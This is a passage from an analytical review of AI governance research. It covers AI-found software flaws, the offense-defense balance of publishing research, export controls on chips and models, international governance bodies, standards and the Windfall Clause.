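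It is also unclear how many findings are real flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from a related Anthropic service, according to VulnCheck. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidate flaws, of which people had reviewed only about 6,000. Most of these problems make the true p higher than 4%, but one has the opposite effect, since a project can mark a flaw as fixed long before its users install the update.

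The figures do show that finding flaws has become much easier than checking and repairing them. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that AI discovery will eventually favour defence but that slow patching will make 2026 and 2027 "bumpy". This is close to what Garfinkel and Dafoe expected. Nobody can tell from their model how long the bad phase will last, because nobody knows how many flaws exist or how many each side has found. Even without that data, the model shows that equal improvements on both sides need not cancel out. It also helps identify what to measure, above all how much the two sides' discoveries overlap and what share of flaws defenders fix.

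### When publishing research helps attackers

Published research can help both attackers and defenders. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a framework for judging whether publication will increase or reduce misuse. How much it helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. It most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. How much it helps defenders depends on the same two factors, and also on whether the warning will bring more people to work on a solution, whether a solution exists and how hard it is to spread.

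Software flaws come out well on nearly all these points. Attackers have a fair chance of finding a given flaw themselves, while a programmer can often write a complete fix within weeks and send it to users over the internet. This is why security researchers usually favour publishing flaws once the software's maker has had time to prepare a patch. (Given how many firms are slow to update, Shevlane and Dafoe were probably a little too optimistic about that last step.)

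Other fields are very different. A researcher who showed in 2003 how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key could offer no simple remedy except abandoning the master-key system. Similarly, a design for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI is often more like these cases because it exploits ordinary social habits by imitating people. Criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and very hard to change. Software that detects AI output helps only partly, since attackers can test their output against it and keep whatever passes. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases. They did not weigh the other benefits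 of openness, such as faster scientific progress, so their conclusion is not an argument for keeping such work secret.

Their main case was GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use the larger versions to mass-produce fake reviews and news, so it held them back and released the model in stages. It described this as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that holding the model back was futile. One of them also objected that in computer security, delays in disclosing software flaws often last only about a month.

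The students showed that some outsiders could replicate the model, but not that an ordinary scammer could. People without the money or skill to train a model gain most from a finished one. There was also no fix for readers' tendency to trust fluent text. OpenAI therefore had reasonable grounds for caution under the framework, but Shevlane and Dafoe had no data on misuse that could show whether the delay prevented any harm.

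In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI faced a similar decision with much higher stakes. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), they announced that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods.

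Unlike with GPT-2, a remedy exists. Newer "post-quantum" standards rely on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. But switching is slow, and the two companies had planned to do it several years from now before they moved the date to the first half of 2027. Defenders can start switching without knowing how the attack works, while the details would greatly help attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework therefore supports announcing the problem but withholding the methods, at least until most important systems have switched.

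Secrecy may not last long, though. Two companies made such discoveries separately, and they acknowledge in their statement that American laboratories "are not the only research labs". Everyone else can now learn from the announcement that there is something to find. Withholding the details also prevents outside experts from judging how serious the weaknesses are or which systems to replace first.

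### Structural risk and other concepts

Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately left structural risks out of their framework. Remco Zwetsloot and Dafoe had introduced the idea of structural risk in a 2019 article for the website Lawfare, in response to the habit of dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse. As GovAI summarises it, AI can change political and economic conditions in ways that push even competent, well-meaning leaders towards risky choices. If AI made attacking easier, for instance, two governments might arm against each other out of fear, and a war could follow without any AI system failing or any criminal obtaining one. Existing conditions can also cause what looks like a simple accident.

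The idea of structural risk was a useful addition because it directs attention to incentives as well as to faulty machines and bad people, but it is very broad. Almost any disaster has some competitive pressure behind it, so calling a risk structural explains little unless one can say which pressure mattered and what would have relieved it.

Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" covers the extreme case of a level of technology at which civilisation is almost certainly devastated unless it has left its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition is roughly today's limited policing and weak global governance.

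Aaron Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe looked at what might happen if AI systems needed much less data to learn. They argued that small firms would not necessarily catch up with companies that own huge collections of data, because the benefit may be multiplicative. If better methods make every firm's product 10% more valuable, a firm with a billion customers gains far more than one with a thousand.

Larks, the reviewer of AI safety groups, doubted that people meant a multiplicative effect when they talked about AI needing less data. That seems fair. A small firm with 10,000 medical scans can't compete if a useful system needs a million, but it can if the requirement drops to 5,000. Tucker and his co-authors did consider that crossing such thresholds could make entirely new uses of AI possible. Which effect is stronger probably varies by industry, and finding out would require data on actual firms.

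Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone criticised the usual division between near-term and long-term AI risks. They thought it conflated several separate questions, and proposed sorting research by its impacts, the capabilities involved, and the certainty and scale of the risk. Larks replied that categories are meant to summarise, and had seen no confusion that the new scheme would clear up. In the paper's example, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni had misread Bostrom, and Larks thought the ordinary "long-term" stereotype would have given Etzioni a more accurate picture.

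Larks was right about the example, and the two old labels are easier to use than four separate scales. But a development can be near in time and still uncertain. Large-scale automated discovery of software flaws was a forecast when Garfinkel and Dafoe wrote about it in 2019, and seven years later volunteers who maintain open-source software were struggling to keep up with the reports.

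## Lessons from history and proposals for rules and institutions

GovAI also studied history to learn about AI. Its longest historical study is the group's first doctoral thesis, Jade Leung's *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (2019). Leung asked who ends up in control of a technology that has uses across the economy, makes its developers rich and matters to national security. She studied three such technologies in the United States: aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography (the science of keeping data secret).

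### Who controls a new technology

Leung's model describes how the roles of governments, companies and researchers change as a technology matures. At first researchers make the basic discoveries, mostly with public money, because the payoff is too uncertain for investors. Once there is a market, companies take over most of the funding and development. Eventually a few large companies dominate, and a shock such as an accident or the rise of a foreign rival pushes the government to reassert itself. By then it no longer leads in the technology, so it relies on laws, especially export controls. Researchers lose influence because they depend on companies for money.

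Biotechnology fits this pattern well. The state paid for much of the early work on genetic engineering. Private investment grew quickly after the Supreme Court allowed a patent on a modified bacterium in 1980, and rules on dangerous research became stricter after the anthrax attacks of 2001. Aerospace fits less well, because its companies have always relied on government contracts and the state has always kept strong influence over them.

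The government tried to regain control of cryptography and largely failed. The National Security Agency (NSA) pressed academics to submit papers for review before publication and promoted weaker encryption. Companies fought the export limits, and Leung concludes that they had won by about 2000. Her cases are therefore better evidence that governments will try to control a strategic technology than that they will succeed.

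Leung predicted seven changes in how the three groups deal with each other, such as the state growing more dependent on companies' technology. Across three cases, that makes 21 predictions, and by her own assessment 16 came true. In the other five, the conflict she predicted never appeared. For example, she predicted that the public would turn on companies for selling to the state, but this happened only in cryptography.

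The score of 16 out of 21 makes the model look better than it is, because Leung refined it using the same three cases. Some of the successful predictions, such as private money replacing public money, would also hold for almost any product that sells. Leung chose the three cases from seven candidates by rating their economic value, relevance to security and range of uses. She excluded nuclear technology, which governments have controlled tightly from the start, because its uses were too narrow. She excluded microprocessors because she rated their relevance to security as "low", which looks strange now that chips are central to American policy towards China. Three cases from one country can suggest what to watch for, but can't show how likely the pattern is to repeat.

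Leung forecast that the US government would increasingly constrain AI companies, mainly through export controls, and she was clearly right. Many people at the time thought the companies were too big to regulate. She also expected companies to split into those that would work with the military and those that would not. Google had dropped a Pentagon contract after its engineers protested, but Leung pointed out that a less prominent company, Anduril, began working on the same project.

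The split has been less clear than she expected. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes an almost year-long feud between the Trump administration and Anthropic, which had insisted on safeguards for military uses of its model Claude. A company that will sell to the military on certain conditions fits neither of Leung's groups. Her forecast that researchers would lose influence is harder to assess, because much of what employees achieve inside a company never becomes public. Leung acknowledged that AI might not follow the pattern, for instance if its researchers proved unusually united.

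### Export controls then and now

Leung, Fischer and Dafoe (2019), in *Export Controls in the Age of AI*, were sceptical of the tool that Leung expected the government to use. The US Commerce Department had announced in November 2018 that it was considering controls on AI and other emerging technologies. Leung and her co-authors concluded that export controls were at best a "niche" tool. (Leung developed much of her thesis's argument on this point while writing the article, so the two are not independent.)

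They argued that export controls work best when a country and its allies dominate the supply of something that is hard to smuggle. Most of AI doesn't meet these conditions. The United States had a monopoly on few of its components, and anyone can send an algorithm over the internet or carry it on a thumb drive. Much of the rest is in people's heads. Limits on people could easily backfire, because more than half of the top AI talent working in the United States were foreign nationals, and the largest group came from China.

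Controls can also hurt the industry of the country that imposes them. Leung and colleagues write that a 1999 law putting communications satellites on the US munitions list contributed to a fall in the American share of the satellite component market, from 90% in 1995 to 56% in 1999. This is poor evidence, since a law passed near the end of that period can't have caused much of the fall. Their cryptography example is stronger. Controls in the 1990s cost American companies hundreds of millions of dollars in sales, and encryption spread abroad anyway.

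The article makes one exception, for the equipment and expertise needed to design and make AI chips. A small number of democracies, including the United States, still had an edge in these, so controls on them could plausibly work. The US government has concentrated its efforts there since October 2022. The Georgetown Journal of International Affairs calls export controls the "primary mechanism" for managing access to advanced chips, and notes that both the Biden and Trump administrations have relied on them. Leung and colleagues were right about where controls had a chance, but "niche" was the wrong word for controls on something AI developers need so badly.

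Two analyses question how well the chip controls have worked. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (April 2026) describes enforcement as leaky and undermined by smuggling, and argues that AI has outgrown a policy built around hardware. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* adds that buyers can hide behind subsidiaries and that foreign suppliers can fill the gap when America's allies have looser rules. It also points to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which built highly capable models despite limits on its computing power.

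DeepSeek is weaker evidence against the controls than it seems. A paper reposted by The Republic of Agora (2025) explains that the company trained its R1 model on Nvidia H800 chips, which the United States did not restrict until October 2023. It reportedly trained an earlier model on chips it had stockpiled before the first controls took effect. DeepSeek's success is therefore better evidence about slow and incomplete rules than about what a strict ban would have done.

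*Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) examines a longer record, that of CoCom, the system through which the United States and its allies kept technology from the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. The list of controlled goods kept growing, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect, and the Soviet Union still obtained key technologies. This account is more pessimistic than that of Leung and colleagues, who thought the Cold War controls had worked for at least some time. They could both be right, because imperfect controls can still cause delay and expense. Nobody knows how far China's AI companies would have got with unrestricted access to chips, so the effect of chip controls on them can't be measured.

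Congress has been trying to stop AI chips from reaching unauthorised locations. The Chip Security Act, still a bill when Chatham House wrote about it, would make companies verify that the chips remain where they are authorised to be.

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used the same powers, export controls, to force the American company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The Brennan Center (2026) described a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using one of the models, Claude Fable 5.

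Leung and colleagues had not foreseen this use of export controls. They argued that software is too easy to copy for export controls to work, which is true of programs that customers download. But customers use a model like Fable 5 on computers run by its developer or a cloud company, and they never receive a copy. The government only had to give orders to one company. This control is easy to enforce, at least until someone steals the model or a foreign company offers one as good.

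The critics mostly had other complaints. Transformer published the objection that Washington had created an arbitrary licensing system that acted only after a release. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on releasing and exporting models could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell their own models, a warning close to the 2019 argument. The administration reportedly finalised a voluntary framework for advanced models in August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls that framework voluntary "in name only".

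China proposed its own controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, the kind of access that Washington cut off in June. The draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, which is sensible because no government can recall a file that people everywhere have downloaded. The draft is too recent to show any effect, but it fits the 2019 warning that rivalry over AI could push the world towards hostile economic blocs.

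### One international body or many

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used history to consider whether the world needs a single organisation for AI. They compared how governance had fared in areas such as trade, which is fairly centralised under the World Trade Organization (WTO), and the environment, which is covered by hundreds of separate agreements.

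The main attraction of a central body is power. Countries take the WTO's rules so seriously that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflict with them. Separate bodies can also work against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to switch to HFCs, chemicals that spare the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases. Countries took decades to amend the protocol to deal with them. Taking part in a single body also costs less, which matters to poor countries and charities that can't send experts to every meeting.

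The first argument against centralising AI governance is that it could be slow. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%, while in the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree to a 38% cut. Cihon and colleagues thought agreement on AI might be especially slow, because a few countries have far more at stake than the rest and companies know more than governments. But the tariff figures are weaker evidence against centralisation than they look, because they suggest that a large membership slows negotiations, and a treaty on one narrow question would have the same problem if every country had to join.

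A central body may also have to choose between strict rules and wide membership. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change kept its legal obligations light so that the American president could join without Senate approval. The countries that lead in AI are among those most likely to resist binding rules. One way to avoid this choice is to negotiate separate agreements on narrower subjects, such as testing autonomous weapons and liability for them, so that the major powers can join some of the agreements.

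Cihon and colleagues concluded that the design details matter most, and that a badly designed central body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". The reviewer Larks fairly remarked that most of these considerations were not specific to AI, which limits how much readers can conclude from the paper. The examples show that each problem can occur, but Cihon and colleagues did not count how often central bodies fail compared with scattered ones.

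They also expected the fragmentation to continue, and it has. When they wrote, countries were negotiating over a French and Canadian proposal for an international panel on AI. It became the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, with its secretariat at the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. In 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. The panel assesses evidence and the dialogue lets governments talk, but neither can order companies to do anything.

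Several countries have founded national institutes for AI safety or security. Under their joint statement from Seoul, as LawAI describes it, the institutes have the fairly narrow job of helping with research, testing and guidance. Germany also plans an institute, but its scope is unsettled, and the government's decision seems mainly to concern how advanced models affect cybersecurity. National institutes are much quicker to create than a treaty organisation. This approach has avoided the problem of a powerful body with bad rules, mainly because it has not created an international body with much power.

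### Standards for AI developers

Peter Cihon's technical report *Standards for AI Governance* explored a more modest way to coordinate. Organisations such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publish agreed standards. They can't force anyone to follow them, but a standard can spread once governments or big customers demand it. A company that must follow a testing procedure to sell in one large market will often find it cheaper to use that procedure everywhere, and may then expect its suppliers to use it too.

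According to GovAI, Cihon worried that the work under way at ISO and the engineers' association IEEE might miss important goals, such as a culture of responsible deployment and the use of safety specifications in basic research. Leading AI laboratories shared these goals but were "conspicuously absent" from the work.

Larks doubted that standards could help much with the long-term problem of making advanced AI safe, because standards usually require people to follow best practice and researchers still had to develop it. This was a strong objection in 2019, and standardising too early may also lock in something useless. But some useful practices don't require a full solution to the safety problem, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release or reporting serious failures.

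More of these practices exist now. Large AI companies have safety frameworks, and government institutes test models. In 2023 ISO and its sister organisation, the IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations should manage AI. Auditors can use it to check whether a company has a process for assessing risks, but a certificate does not show that any particular model is safe.

Cihon's proposal gives good reasons to think that a standard could spread, but it doesn't show that a standard would make AI safer. One way to test that would be to compare how often certified and uncertified companies release models with serious faults, though the results would be hard to interpret because careful companies are more likely to seek certification.

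### The Windfall Clause

Cullen O'Keefe, Cihon and four colleagues at GovAI proposed a Windfall Clause, under which an AI developer would promise in advance to give away a substantial part of its profits if transformative AI ever earned it an extremely large share of the world economy. The money would benefit humanity in general.

The idea is clever because companies would sign early, while a windfall seems remote and the promise is cheap. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company promises to give away half of any yearly profit above $1 trillion. In a year with a profit of $100 billion, it owes nothing. In a year with a profit of $3 trillion, it gives away $1 trillion and keeps $2 trillion. If its directors think there is a one in a thousand chance of such a year, the expected cost for that year is $1 billion. If they think the chance is one in ten, the expected cost is $100 billion.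 Companies therefore have less and less reason to sign as the windfall gets closer.

Shareholders might object that directors have no right to give away their money. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, allows corporate donations, and its courts have generally required only that a gift be reasonable. A court might treat a $1 trillion donation differently because it would be far larger than any ordinary one. The directors' best defence would be that they made the promise when it cost little and earned the company goodwill.

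Larks agreed that the commitment would cost almost nothing at first and could be extremely valuable to society if one company pulled far ahead of the rest. But Larks was not enthusiastic, mainly because the clause would do little to reduce existential risk, and preferred ideas such as encouraging AI companies to merge. Larks was right about the risk, since a company that loses control of a dangerous system can't make up for it with a donation. The clause might slightly weaken the motive to race by leaving the winner with less, but the winner in the example above still keeps $2 trillion. The better argument for the clause is that AI could go well technically and still leave most people with little share in the gains.

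GovAI wrote in its 2020 report that the project inspired the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies and other groups, to launch its Shared Prosperity Initiative. If the Partnership on AI agrees, that is real influence, but much less than getting a company to sign the clause. GovAI did not name any company that had signed it.

A signed promise might not still hold after the event it was meant for. O'Keefe examined this problem in the technical report "Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times". Existing law sometimes lets people cancel or adjust a contract, for instance when circumstances have changed so much that it has become a fundamentally different bargain. Such rules can bring an agreement closer to what the parties meant. A windfall promise might need this flexibility, since nobody knows what a company or a profit will look like after such a change. Larks worried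 that rewriting contracts later would help the powerful take from everyone left behind, and thought the harder problem was making a group that had suddenly become much stronger keep its word at all. The Windfall Clause carries this risk, because the company that owes the money would have the best lawyers and the most to gain from a new interpretation.
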